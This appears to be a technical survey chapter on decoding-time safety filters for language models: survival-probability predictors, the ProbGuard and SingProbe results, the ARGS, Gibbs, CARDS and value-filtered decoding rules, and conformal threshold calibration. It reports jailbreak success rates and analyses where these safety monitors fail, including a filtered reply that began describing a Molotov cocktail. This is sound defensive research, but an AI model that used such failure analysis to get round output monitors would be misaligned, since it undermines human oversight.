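The usual approach is to sample outputs from the base model and train on every prefix of each one. A 500-token output yields 500 training examples, but they all share one ending and therefore provide only one independent label. Huang and colleagues train only on prefixes of 5 to 15 tokens, which fits their aim of stopping an answer near its start.

Sampled prefixes also omit many tokens that a decoder must score. Yang and Klein's decoder considers the 200 most probable candidates at each step, and some of them follow a given prefix less than once in 10,000 samples. As with rollouts, a developer can append such tokens without sampling them, and the labels remain valid because h after a token does not depend on how the token was chosen.

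### Three training targets

The simplest target is the label of the finished output, copied to each of its prefixes. For an output with prefixes s₁, s₂, … and final label r (1 for safe, 0 for a violation), the loss is the binary cross-entropy

L = −Σₜ [ r log g(sₜ) + (1 − r) log(1 − g(sₜ)) ].

This gives the prefix A the label 1 in some outputs and 0 in others, but the loss is lowest when the model predicts the average label. A share h(s) of the outputs that pass through a prefix s end safely, so the average loss at s for a prediction g is −h log g − (1 − h) log(1 − g). Its derivative with respect to g is zero at g = h. Nine in ten of the labels for A are 0, so the best prediction for A is 0.1.

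Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use squared error with the same copied labels. They show that if the base model generated the outputs and regularity conditions hold, this training converges to a stationary point of the loss measured against the true values. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) keeps the name FUDGE for the cross-entropy version and calls the squared-error version CD-FUDGE.

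The second target is the safe fraction y of n rollouts from the prefix. The loss for one prefix has the same form, with y in place of r:

L = −[ y log g(s) + (1 − y) log(1 − g(s)) ].

A single label has variance h(1 − h), and the fraction from n rollouts has variance h(1 − h)/n. After A, 16 rollouts reduce the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.075. But the loss for the fraction equals the average of the losses for the 16 separate labels, so rollouts do not change what the predictor converges to. They use the sampling budget to get accurate estimates for a few prefixes rather than noisy labels for many. Covering more prefixes may be better for a predictor that must handle new prompts. Rollouts have a clearer advantage in testing, where they show how far g(s) is from h(s) at a particular prefix.

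The third target is bootstrapped, meaning that it comes from the predictor's own output one token later. Mudgal and colleagues call this version CD-Q. Its target and loss are

yₜ = Σᵥ p(v | sₜ) g(sₜv) before the end, and yₜ = r at the end,

L = ½ Σₜ (g(sₜ) − yₜ)²,

and the training procedure treats yₜ as a constant when it updates the weights. This is the recursion for h with predictions in place of true values. The target does not depend on which ending the model happened to draw, so it is less noisy. The text can also come from another source, because the average uses the base model's probabilities, which the builder has to compute during training.

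Training on later predictions introduces bias, because an error in a later prediction spreads to earlier ones. If the predictor gives 0.3 after A instead of 0.1 and is correct after B and C, the target at the start is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.39 instead of 0.29. Corrections can also take many passes to reach the earliest predictions. If all predictions start at 0.5, the first pass corrects only the scores of complete outputs, the second corrects A, B and C, and the third corrects the start. A table of values for 500-token outputs could need 500 passes, though a network that generalizes between prefixes may need far fewer.

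| Target for a prefix | Right on average? | Variance from sampling | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label of the finished output | Yes, if the base model wrote the rest | h(1 − h) | One label per output |
| Safe fraction of n rollouts | Yes | h(1 − h)/n | n continuations and n labels per prefix |
| Prediction one token later | Only if later predictions are right | None before the end | The base model's probabilities at every step |

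Mudgal and colleagues compared the copied and bootstrapped targets on a small Google model, PaLM 2-XXS. When the goal was longer replies, the scorer trained on copied labels made much noisier predictions and was worse at choosing between blocks of several tokens, which they suspect was due to the noise. The two scorers did about equally well on pairs of replies that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, picking the preferred reply in 62.9% (copied) and 63.1% (bootstrapped) of test pairs. The reward model that had supplied their training scores picked it in 70.9%. The harmlessness reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability, so the scorers trained on it predicted an expected score rather than a survival probability.

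### Forecasts from the first ten tokens

ProbGuard directly tests the rollout target. Huang and colleagues took 3,000 harmful prompts from three safety datasets, PKU, WildGuard and SEval. From each early prefix they sampled 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens at temperature 1.0, and the judge model CalibEval labelled them. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to output the fraction labelled unsafe, and tested this predictor on 1,000 other prompts from each dataset with three protected models.

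The table gives the Brier score after ten tokens, calculated here as the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the fraction of the 16 rollouts that were unsafe. The figures in brackets are for Qwen3Guard-Stream, the best on average of the 13 baselines.

| Protected model | PKU | WildGuard | SEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.014 (0.115) | 0.022 (0.117) | 0.056 (0.254) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.023 (0.192) | 0.033 (0.162) | 0.069 (0.316) |
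| Gemma 2 9B | 0.004 (0.010) | 0.012 (0.039) | 0.027 (0.070) |

The typical error, measured as the square root of the Brier score, is about 12 percentage points for Qwen3-8B on PKU and 26 points for Llama 3 8B on SEval, which is too large for a strict threshold. ShieldHead had a slightly lower calibration error than the paper's method on Llama 3 with SEval (0.094 against 0.099), although the abstract claims the best calibration in all nine settings.

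Most of the gain over the other methods seems to come from the target and the training data. Huang and colleagues trained their predictor to estimate what fraction of 16 continuations a judge would flag, while the competing guard models learned to classify text as safe or unsafe. With the same targets but ordinary tokens as input, the predictor's Brier score for Qwen3-8B on PKU was 0.016, almost as good as the 0.014 it achieved with probability blends. A version that read hidden states scored 0.089.

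Part of the remaining error is noise in the targets, which a better predictor could not remove. In the same setting, fractions from 16 rollouts differed from fractions from 128 by a root mean square of 0.071. Squared, this is 0.005, about a third of ProbGuard's score.

These scores do not reflect the judge's mistakes, because CalibEval labelled both the training and the test continuations. It flagged 5.8% of the PKU responses that annotators had marked safe. If it flagged safe rollouts at the same rate, a prefix with no risk would have an average target of about 0.06. The annotations may not be the right standard, however, since GPT-5 flagged 41% of the same safe-marked responses.

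Huang and colleagues also used the predicted risk to stop answers after ten tokens. This lowered the average success rate of six jailbreak attacks on Qwen3-8B from 53.8% to 0.8% on one set of harmful requests and from 37.8% to 0.7% on another. With Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, the rates were 3.7% and 1.2%. The test contains no harmless requests, so it doesn't measure how often a system intervenes unnecessarily, and a system that stopped every answer would score 0%.

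### A harm detector used as a forecast

Ant Group avoided rollouts in training because generating and judging several continuations for every prefix is expensive. Its training data has one safety label per response, and the loss gives some tokens more weight than others. If qₜ is the probe's current estimate that the response is unsafe at token t, the weight of that token's cross-entropy is proportional to

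exp(β qₜ / c),

where c is a constant and β rises from 0 to 1 as the estimates start to differ from each other. Early in training all tokens count equally. Later, the tokens that the probe rates as riskiest dominate.

Ant Group's reason is that an unsafe response often starts with harmless text, and copying the label "unsafe" to that text trains the probe to flag it. This is a fault in a detector of existing harm, but a survival predictor should behave this way, because a harmless opening that leads to a violation 30% of the time should get a risk of 0.3. There is therefore no reason to expect SingProbe's score to equal 1 − h, but it may still rank prefixes by how likely they are to end in a violation.

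To test this, Ant Group took 500 prompts, each with the start of a response that was safe so far, and recorded the score at the last token. The base model, Ling-3.0-flash, then wrote eight continuations of each, and a separate guard model judged whether they were safe. The unsafe rate was about 2% in the lowest-scoring group, rose steadily from 8% to 20% across the middle groups, and reached 43% in the highest-scoring group, compared with 12% overall. The score therefore helps predict whether a continuation will be unsafe, but more than half of the continuations were safe even in the highest-scoring group.

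A second experiment simulated a decoder that drops risky branches. Ant Group chose 16 prefixes where three to five of the eight continuations had been unsafe. They sampled 24 different 64-token chunks from each prefix, scored the end of every chunk, and sampled eight continuations from there. This produced 384 branches and 3,072 judged outputs.

| Share of branches dropped | Unsafe rate, random choice | Unsafe rate, highest scores dropped | Unsafe rate, best possible choice |
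|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.22 | near 0 |

The unsafe rate fell from 0.76 to 0.53 when half the branches were dropped, so about 99% of the dropped branches must have been unsafe. The probe therefore reliably identified branches that were almost certain to be unsafe, but it was less good at picking the safest few. The ranking may also have compared branches across all 16 prompts, in which case some of the improvement came from keeping branches of easier prompts, which a decoder answering a single prompt cannot do.

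The starting rate of 0.76 is higher than expected, because the selection rule allowed at most five unsafe continuations in eight, or 0.63, and survival probability should stay the same on average while the base model writes. The rate may be higher because the chunks had to differ from each other, so rare chunks counted as much as common ones.

### When unsafe outputs are rare

If the base model rarely produces violations, the predictor has few to learn from. At a risk of 0.1%, 100,000 sampled outputs contain about 100 violations, and a predictor that assigns 0.1% to every prefix has a Brier score of only 0.001, even though it can't distinguish risky prefixes from safe ones. In a test where Ling-3.0-flash generated text freely, SingProbe agreed with the majority of three other detectors on 96% of responses. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of flagged responses that are unsafe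 with the share of unsafe responses that are flagged, was only 0.65. Ant Group attributes the low F1 score largely to the small number of unsafe responses.

Builders often respond by training on equal numbers of safe and unsafe outputs. Yang and Klein left their classes unbalanced but thought that balancing would probably help. It does give the predictor more violations to learn from, but it also inflates every predicted risk. If the real share of unsafe outputs is π and half the training outputs are unsafe, the correct odds are

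risk / (1 − risk) = predicted odds × π / (1 − π).

If π = 1%, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to a true risk of 1%, and a predicted risk of 90% to about 8%. The correction is valid only if the builder rebalanced the data by randomly dropping or repeating outputs within each class. If the extra violations came from jailbreak prompts or from a model trained to misbehave, no single correction factor will fix the predictions.

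### Another writer, another future

A prefix's survival probability depends on which model continues it. Of Ant Group's 500 safe prefixes, 350 (70%) came from responses that later became unsafe, but when Ling-3.0-flash continued the prefixes, only 12% of the outputs were unsafe. A predictor trained on the labels of the original responses would have greatly overstated this model's risk.

When a scorer is applied to a different model, its ranking of outputs can remain more reliable than its probabilities. Mudgal and colleagues applied their bootstrapped scorer to two other PaLM 2 models without retraining it, and it performed about as well as picking the best of several complete replies. This use only requires the scorer to rank better text higher. A rule such as "reject anything below 0.5" also requires accurate probabilities, which their test does not measure.

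Training prompts cause a similar problem. A predictor trained only on harmful requests has no harmless examples from which to learn that the same opening is usually fine. ProbGuard's good scores on the three source datasets do not show how it behaves on ordinary traffic.

The decoder itself also creates a mismatch, because it keeps intervening while the training target describes the base model. Einbinder and colleagues prove that this mismatch is harmless for their filter if the values are exact. From every prefix that the filter can reach, survival is at least as likely with the filter as with the base model, so h never overestimates the probability of survival with the filter.

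Learned values lack this protection, because picking the best of many candidates favours overestimates, as it does with small batches of rollouts. Suppose 20 candidates all have a survival probability of 0.8, and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 20 predictions averages about 0.99. Retraining on the decoder's own outputs adds overestimated prefixes to the training set, but the builder may have to repeat it, since each new predictor changes the decoder's choices.

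### Checking calibration

A predictor is calibrated if, among the prefixes to which it gives a risk of 20%, about 20% lead to violations. To check this, a builder takes prefixes that played no part in training, lets the base model finish each one, and groups them by predicted risk. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 prefixes from different prompts and one continuation each:

| Predicted risk | Prefixes | Average prediction | Violations | Observed rate | Gap |
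|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 700 | 0.04 | 42 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 150 | 0.30 | 36 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 80 | 0.50 | 32 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 40 | 0.70 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 30 | 0.90 | 27 | 0.90 | 0 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of prefixes:

0.7 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.06 + 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.10 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.035.

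The large gaps in the middle rows may be due to chance. With 24 violations in 40 prefixes, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 43% to 75%, which includes the predicted 70%. The first row's interval, 4.4% to 8.0%, excludes the predicted 4%. This is the only gap that sampling error does not easily explain. It also matters most, because a decoder will accept nearly all of these prefixes, and they account for 42 of the 161 violations.

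Wide groups can hide this kind of error. Huang and colleagues use ten groups of equal width, so prefixes with predicted risks of 0.1% and 9% fall into the same one. A builder who wants to reject anything above 1% needs several groups below and around 1%, with enough prefixes in each to see violations. Repeating the table for separate topics, languages and prefix lengths also helps, because overestimates in one can cancel underestimates in another. Huang and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.023 after 5 tokens and 0.014 after 20, the longest prefix they tested.

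Good calibration alone does not make a predictor useful for choosing tokens. In the toy case, a predictor that gives 0.29 after A, B and C alike is perfectly calibrated, because 29% of all outputs are safe, but it does not help the decoder choose B. The Brier score does separate this predictor from one that gives the exact survival probabilities. Measured against single labels, the constant prediction scores 0.29 × 0.71 = 0.206 and the exact probabilities score 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.093. The exact probabilities score above zero because each label records how only one continuation ended. Measured against a very large number of rollouts per prefix, they would score 0 and the constant prediction 0.113. Brier scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of continuations per prefix.

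## Choosing the next token with the estimate

Once a decoder has a survival estimate for each candidate token, it needs a rule for combining the estimate with the token's probability. Some rules add the two numbers, some multiply the probability by a function of the estimate, and some use the estimate only to decide which tokens to allow. In the toy case, these rules give different results even with exact estimates. As before, p is the base model's probability of a token, h is the survival probability, and g is a learned prediction of h.

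### Adding the estimate to the probability

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the k tokens that the model ranks highest and give each one the score

model output for the token + w × r(text with the token added),

where r is a reward model, a network trained on pairs of replies to score the preferred one higher. The decoder emits the token with the highest score. Einbinder and colleagues use the same rule with p as the model output and a predicted survival probability as r. With exact values, the toy scores are 0.5 + 0.1w for A, 0.3 + 0.8w for B and 0.2 for C.

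B scores higher than A when 0.7w exceeds 0.2, which means w is above about 0.29. Below that weight, the decoder always writes A and then its unsafe ending, because 0.9 is more than 0.1 + w. Above it, the decoder always writes B and then the safe ending, so the share of safe outputs jumps from 0 to 100% at that weight.

That value varies by prefix because it depends on the gap between the tokens' probabilities. If a doomed token had probability 0.95 and an alternative with h = 0.8 had probability 0.05, w would have to exceed 1.125. But at that weight, a token with probability 0.01 and h = 0.95 scores higher than one with probability 0.3 and h = 0.65, which may produce odd text. Limiting the choice to the top k tokens reduces this risk.

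On a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with k = 10 and w = 1.5, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding. Some increase was to be expected, because the same reward model was used to steer the decoder and measure the gain. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 rated the ARGS reply as better or tied 64.33% of the time. When Khanov and colleagues raised w further, the average reward began to fall. They suspect that a high weight favours short-term reward, which could plausibly result from scoring unfinished text with a model trained on complete replies. Because it relies on such scores, ARGS is closer to a local rule than to lookahead.

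### Multiplying by an exponential

The Gibbs rule multiplies each token's probability by an exponential of its survival probability:

q(v | s) ∝ p(v | s) × exp(λ h(sv)).

Mudgal and colleagues prove that only this distribution maximizes λ times the average h after the next token, minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the base model. If the model output in ARGS is a logit, the sampling version of ARGS at temperature 1 is the same rule restricted to the top k tokens.

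With λ = 5, the weights in the toy case are 0.5 × e^0.5 = 0.82 for A, 0.3 × e^4 = 16.38 for B and 0.2 × e^0 = 0.2 for C. Rescaled, they give probabilities of 0.047, 0.941 and 0.011. C still has a probability of about 1%, although every continuation from it is a violation, because the exponential of zero is 1. A larger λ makes C less likely but never reduces its probability to zero. If 50 steps in a long reply had these probabilities, the decoder would pick a token with no safe continuation at least once in about 44% of replies.

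Einbinder and colleagues derive the same rule from a constraint. Among all next-token distributions whose average h is at least c, they find the one closest to the base model, which is the Gibbs rule with a λ that varies between prefixes. λ is zero where the base model's average is already at least c, and otherwise just large enough to raise the average to c. For c = 0.5 in the toy case, λ is 1.65 and the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.31, 0.59 and 0.10. The average is then 0.31 × 0.1 + 0.59 × 0.8 = 0.50, so B's high value offsets the one-in-ten chance of choosing C.

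Exact conditioning multiplies p by h itself, so C gets probability zero. The Gibbs rule does not approach this result as λ grows. Instead, it puts all the probability on B, the token with the highest h. The difference comes from where the exponential is applied. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that if the exponential weights apply to complete outputs, a prefix must be weighted by the average of exp(λr) over its endings, where r is the final score. The token-level rule takes the exponential of the average score instead. With a yes-or-no judge, the correct weight is

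1 + h × (e^λ − 1).

At λ = 5 this gives 0.180, 0.816 and 0.005, close to the exact values of 0.172, 0.828 and 0. The gap shrinks to zero as λ grows.

### Accepting or rejecting drafts

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, apply the estimate to short segments. Their method, CARDS, lets the base model draft a segment and ends it where the model becomes unsure of the next token, since models tend to be confident within a phrase and less so at the start of a new one. A reward model scores the text with the draft added, and the decoder keeps the draft with probability

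min{1, exp((score − τ)/β)}.

The decoder accepts every draft that scores above τ, so raising a score further above τ brings no advantage. When it rejects a draft, it samples another. If every score is below τ, accepted drafts follow the Gibbs rule with λ = 1/β. As β shrinks towards zero, τ becomes a hard threshold.

The table applies these rules to the first token of the toy case, with h as the score and single tokens as CARDS segments.

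| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| ARGS, w below 0.29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ARGS, w above 0.29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gibbs rule, λ = 5 | 0.047 | 0.941 | 0.011 |
| CARDS, τ = 0.5 and β = 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.966 | 0.004 |
| Exact conditioning | 0.172 | 0.828 | 0 |
| Hard threshold of 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The original CARDS needs a reward model whose scores for unfinished text predict its scores for full replies. Li and colleagues found a strong correlation between the rewards for their segments and for the full replies. *TreeBoN* (2024) disputes this for replies longer than 128 tokens. In its tests, the reward after a third of the reply correlated little with the final reward, even when the text broke off at a natural point. A survival predictor should do better because it is trained to predict how the reply ends.

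Li and colleagues also raise τ steadily during a reply, because longer prefixes had higher rewards on average. That reason does not apply to the survival probability, which is a martingale, so its average stays constant as the prefix grows.

### Filtering by survival probability

Value-filtered decoding, the method that Einbinder and colleagues propose, uses the hard threshold. At each prefix it looks for the distribution q that solves

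minimize KL(q ‖ p) subject to q(v | s) = 0 whenever h(sv) < c.

The Gibbs constraint applies to the average over tokens, while this one applies to every token separately. The solution is a hard mask on the tokens below c. Let Z be the total base probability of the tokens that remain. The proof is one line. Call this filtered distribution p_c. For any q that satisfies the constraint,

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p_c) + log(1/Z).

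The second term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only if q equals p_c.

The decoder does not need to score the whole vocabulary. In the experiments it works as follows:

1. Draw a token from the base model and compute g with that token added.
2. If g is at least c, emit the token.
3. Otherwise draw K − 1 more tokens and emit the first one that passes.
4. If none passes, emit the drawn token with the highest g.

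The first token to pass is an exact sample from the filtered distribution, because the base model proposes permitted tokens in the right proportions. The fourth step is a fallback that keeps the decoder running, but it emits a token whose estimate is below the threshold.

In one of their examples, a user asked Mistral 7B how to open all the fire hydrants in town. With and without the filter, the model began by explaining that tampering with hydrants is illegal without proper approval. The unmodified model used the word "permission" and went on to give instructions, while the filtered version used "authorization" and advised against it. The two words mean nearly the same thing, so a check on the word alone would give no basis for preferring either.

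### What the filter guarantees with exact values

Suppose the filter uses the exact value of h. Because h before a token equals the average of h after it, a prefix with h of at least c has at least one next token that keeps h at c or above. The filter permits that token, and every token it permits leads to another such prefix, so once the decoder reaches one, a permitted token always exists. Einbinder and colleagues assume that permitted tokens exist, but with exact values this assumption is needed only for the first token. In the toy case, no first token is permitted if c is above 0.8.

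The same average shows how easy it is to find a permitted token. Permitted tokens have h of at most 1 and the others have h below c, so h(s) is at most Z + (1 − Z)c, and therefore

Z ≥ (h(s) − c) / (1 − c).

With h(s) = 0.6 and c = 0.5, permitted tokens have a total probability of at least 0.2, so the chance that 40 draws include none of them is at most about 0.01%. With h(s) = 0.51, that upper bound rises to about 45%. The fallback can therefore occur even with exact values when the prefix is just above the threshold.

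Filtering also never lowers the chance of a safe output. The proof is by induction backward from complete outputs, where survival with the filter and survival with the base model both equal the judge's label. Suppose the filter does at least as well as the base model from every permitted prefix one token longer than s. Then its survival probability at s is at least the average of h over the permitted tokens, which is at least h(s) because the filter removes only the lowest values. Repeating this step back to the prompt completes the proof.

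It follows that survival with the filter is at least c at every prefix it reaches after the first token. Einbinder and colleagues state this as a safety floor, but with exact values and no fallback the floor is actually 1, because h is either 0 or 1 after the last token and any c above zero therefore blocks every token that completes a violation. The threshold then affects only which safe outputs the decoder writes. In the toy case, c = 0.05 keeps A and B in their base proportions and forces the safe ending after each, and the resulting output distribution is 1.75 nats from the base model. With c = 0.5, the only output is B with its safe ending, and the distance is 1.43 nats. Exact conditioning gives a distance of 1.24 nats.

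With exact values, a builder who wanted to leave safe outputs alone could choose a very low threshold and still have no violations. A higher threshold mainly protects against errors in g.

### Bounding unnecessary interventions

If the decoder rejects a token in an output that would have been safe, the intervention is unnecessary. With exact values, this happens when h falls below c at some point in a safe output from the base model. Einbinder and colleagues bound how often it happens. In this subsection only, let p be the survival probability at the prompt. They track the ratio

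S = [(1 − h)/h] × [p/(1 − p)],

which compares the odds of a violation now with the odds at the start. By Bayes' rule, S also equals the probability of the text so far among unsafe outputs, divided by its probability among safe ones. It starts at 1. Among safe outputs, its average stays at 1, because averaging a likelihood ratio over the distribution in its denominator cancels that denominator and leaves probabilities that add up to one.

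Ville's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with this property reaches a level x in at most a share 1/x of cases. If it did so more often, stopping at x would give an average above 1. Since h is below c exactly when S is above [(1 − c)/c] × [p/(1 − p)], the share of safe outputs that the filter disturbs is at most

[c/(1 − c)] × [(1 − p)/p].

For several prompts, the second factor is an average over safe outputs. The proof assumes that h is never exactly 0 or 1. In the toy case, h is 0 after C, and the average of S then falls below 1. The inequality still holds because it only requires that the average never rise.

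With p = 0.9 and c = 0.3, the bound is 0.429 × 0.111 = 4.8%. For the toy case with c = 0.5, it is 0.71/0.29 = 2.4, which is uninformative because a share cannot exceed 1. The true share is 17%, because the filter rejects A, and A with its safe ending has probability 0.05 out of the total 0.29 for safe outputs. For a single prompt, the bound is below 1 only if c is below p.

Each prompt contributes safe outputs in proportion to its own p, which cancels the p in the denominator, so the average over prompts is the overall unsafe share divided by the overall safe share. A builder can therefore compute the bound without knowing the risk of any single prompt. If 14% of the base model's outputs are unsafe across all prompts, the bound for c = 0.3 is 0.429 × 0.14/0.86 = 7.0%.

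### Calibrating the threshold

The bound fails for a learned predictor because a ratio computed from g is not a likelihood ratio, and its average can drift. Each token also adds a chance of error. If g wrongly falls below c with probability 1 in 1,000 at each token, independently, the filter disturbs 39% of safe 500-token outputs.

Einbinder and colleagues restore a guarantee with a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, which chooses a setting from held-out data so that the average loss on the next case stays below a target α. Here the held-out data are n safe outputs from the base model. For each one, the program records the lowest g along the text, because the filter disturbs the output exactly when this minimum is below c. It then chooses the largest c for which at most

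⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1

of the n minimums are below c, where the brackets mean rounding down.

With 860 safe outputs and α = 5%, 42 of them may have minimums below c, so c is the 43rd smallest minimum. If a new safe output comes from the same source, its minimum is equally likely to take any of the 861 places in the combined ranking. It falls below c in 43 of those places, so the probability is 4.99%, however bad the predictor is.

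But a predictor that gave random scores could pass the same calibration and would intervene in about 5% of unsafe outputs as well. The 5% is an average, so the rate can be much higher for a topic on which g tends to dip. The guarantee also no longer applies if users start sending different kinds of prompts.

The method requires the loss to move in one direction as the threshold changes. Unnecessary interventions meet this condition, since raising c can only add to them. The share of violations after filtering may not meet it, because with an imperfect g a stricter threshold can sometimes redirect a text to a worse ending. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their procedure can miss its target by an arbitrary amount when the loss does not meet the condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives guarantees for these losses, which a builder would need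 to calibrate for safety directly.

### How errors in the estimate change the choice

A threshold ignores errors that do not move a token across it, while the Gibbs rule responds to every error. Einbinder and colleagues calculate the worst case when each g is within η of h. For the Gibbs rule, the total variation distance between the intended and actual next-token distributions is at most tanh(λη/2). For the threshold it is

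max{ M₊/Z, M₋/(Z − M₊ + M₋) },

where M₊ is the base probability of tokens less than η above c (or exactly at c), and M₋ is the base probability of tokens up to η below it.

In the toy case with c = 0.5 and η = 0.1, no token is close enough to the threshold to change sides, so the distance is zero. For the Gibbs rule with λ = 5, the bound on the distance is 0.24, and the largest distance that the allowed errors can produce with these three tokens is 0.09.

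The comparison reverses when a token's estimate is near the threshold. With c = 0.15 and η = 0.06, an error can raise A's estimate from 0.10 to 0.16. The filter then permits A, and its probability goes from zero to 0.625. The Gibbs bound for the same error is 0.15. The filter is therefore more robust only if most of the probability belongs to tokens whose estimates are well above or below c.

### The experiments

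Einbinder and colleagues used Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B as base models. They took prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, three datasets for training and testing the safety of assistants. They compared their filter with ordinary sampling, ARGS, CARDS and the Gibbs rule, and gave all the steering methods the same predictor and 40 candidates per token. Each point on their trade-off curves averages 500 prompts. They used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether replies were harmless, and its verdicts matched their own on 91.4% of a balanced sample of 280.

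The filter's replies stayed much closer in meaning to the base model's than the other methods' replies did. At a given level of safety, they were about as helpful as the other methods' replies and sometimes more helpful, though not more helpful on PKU-SafeRLHF. Most of the benefit came from replies that were already safe, where the other methods lost quality. On unsafe replies, the methods performed about equally well.

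These are the results on HH-RLHF, where 84% of the base model's replies were harmless:

| Target α | Harmless | Helpful | Identical to the base model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.830 | 0.500 | 0.832 |
| 0.25 | 0.895 | 0.475 | 0.636 |
| 0.45 | 0.935 | 0.450 | 0.442 |
| 0.65 | 0.960 | 0.430 | 0.314 |
| 0.85 | 0.960 | 0.420 | 0.128 |

At the strictest limit on unnecessary interventions, the filter made replies no safer, even though it changed about 17% of them. If it changed 5% of the safe replies, it changed roughly four fifths of the unsafe ones, and most of those must have become other unsafe replies. The predictor evidently detected the risk, but choosing tokens just above a low threshold did not avoid it. To make 93.5% of replies harmless, the filter had to be allowed to change up to 45% of safe ones.

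With exact values, even the lowest threshold would have prevented every violation, so errors in g must account for much of the shortfall. The predictor ranked replies well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 to 0.96, but its calibration error was between 0.13 and 0.20. One likely cause is the training loss, which gives unsafe examples a weight of 0.7 and safe ones 0.3. These weights alone would turn a true survival probability of 0.90 into a prediction of 0.79. In some published examples, filtering also made the reply less safe. In one, the base model declined to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, but the filtered reply started to describe how.

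The helpfulness scores are hard to interpret because the judge's instructions count compliance with a harmful request as helpful and a refusal as unhelpful. Part of the fall from 0.50 to 0.42 may therefore come from refusals that the filter was meant to produce. The last column is also hard to compare with other methods. Einbinder and colleagues report that the other methods changed every reply, but a sampler that draws new tokens will almost never reproduce a long text, even if it barely changes the probabilities. The filter, by contrast, keeps the token the base model sampled whenever that token passes.

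With 40 candidates, the fallback rate was at most 9.5% on every dataset at moderate settings (α up to 0.65). On HH-RLHF at α = 0.85 it was 68%, and it stayed near 70% whether the decoder drew 10 candidates or 80. If unlucky draws had caused these fallbacks, drawing more candidates would have made them much rarer, so probably almost no tokens passed at these steps. Einbinder and colleagues advise against such a high α because it does little to preserve the base model's behaviour.

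They also added random noise to g, with a standard deviation of up to twice the natural variation of g within a reply. The filter produced more harmless replies than the Gibbs rule in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and noise level, counting those without noise. The largest gap was on PKU-SafeRLHF:

| Noise, relative to the natural variation | Filter | Gibbs rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.935 | 0.795 |
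| 0.25 | 0.920 | 0.830 |
| 0.5 | 0.910 | 0.825 |
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.825 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.795 |

The base model's rate was 0.76. The 14 out of 15 result is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. Noise reduced the filter's rate by up to 0.085 and never reduced that of the Gibbs rule, so the filter stayed ahead because its rate was already higher without noise. The Gibbs rule ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest of the five strengths in the main comparison, at which a token certain to end safely gains only a factor of 1.22 over one certain to end unsafely. The filter ran at α = 0.85 on this dataset, the value that Einbinder and colleagues advise against. They chose these settings to give both methods a similar estimated c, but matching the methods on safety without noise would have been a more direct test.

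Einbinder and colleagues name three limits of their method. It needs a trained predictor and a held-out set of safe outputs, it treats safety as a yes-or-no label, and it gets that label only when the reply is complete. They expect it can handle graded scores and several objectives at once, for instance with a separate threshold for each objective.

### Which rule to use

The filter suits an assistant whose replies are mostly safe already, if the developer wants to leave those replies unchanged and can collect a few hundred safe outputs for calibration. It needs a predictor that separates good tokens from bad ones around c, but the predictions do not have to be accurate probabilities. The HH-RLHF results suggest that the filter alone may add little safety if the developer will not accept many unnecessary interventions. In that case, a fixed refusal may be a better response when g drops.

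Exact conditioning is the better choice when it is important to preserve the base model's mix of safe outputs, for example when sampling varied stories that must all meet a rule. It multiplies each token's probability by the estimate, so relative errors matter. Estimating 0.02 when the true value is 0.01 doubles a token's weight relative to the others, although the absolute error is only 0.01. Predictors are least reliable at these low values if their training data contained few safe continuations of such prefixes.

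The Gibbs rule suits graded goals such as politeness, where a slightly worse token is acceptable if it is much more natural. It also works with scores that are not probabilities. It is not enough on its own for a rule that the output must never break, because tokens that make a violation unavoidable keep some probability. Removing tokens with very low g before reweighting the rest would avoid most of that problem, but would add a second setting to tune.

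CARDS allows the same gradual trade-off with fewer score evaluations, as long as the score is reliable at the end of a segment, but it may discard a whole segment because of one bad token. ARGS is the simplest to build, and its greedy form gives repeatable output, which helps with debugging. Its weight must be retuned for each model and scorer, because the sum can't be interpreted as a probability and nothing in it limits how often the decoder changes a safe reply.

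## Steering hidden states with reachability and barrier functions

The rules in the previous section adjust the next-token probabilities after the model computes them. A decoder can also act earlier by changing the hidden state from which the model computes those probabilities.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new vector for that token. Steering adds a vector u to the output z of one layer, and the remaining layers continue from z + u. The effect is easiest to see at the last layer, where, apart from a normalization step, the logit of a token v is the dot product of z with a fixed vector w_v. Adding u therefore multiplies the probability of v by exp(w_v · u), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

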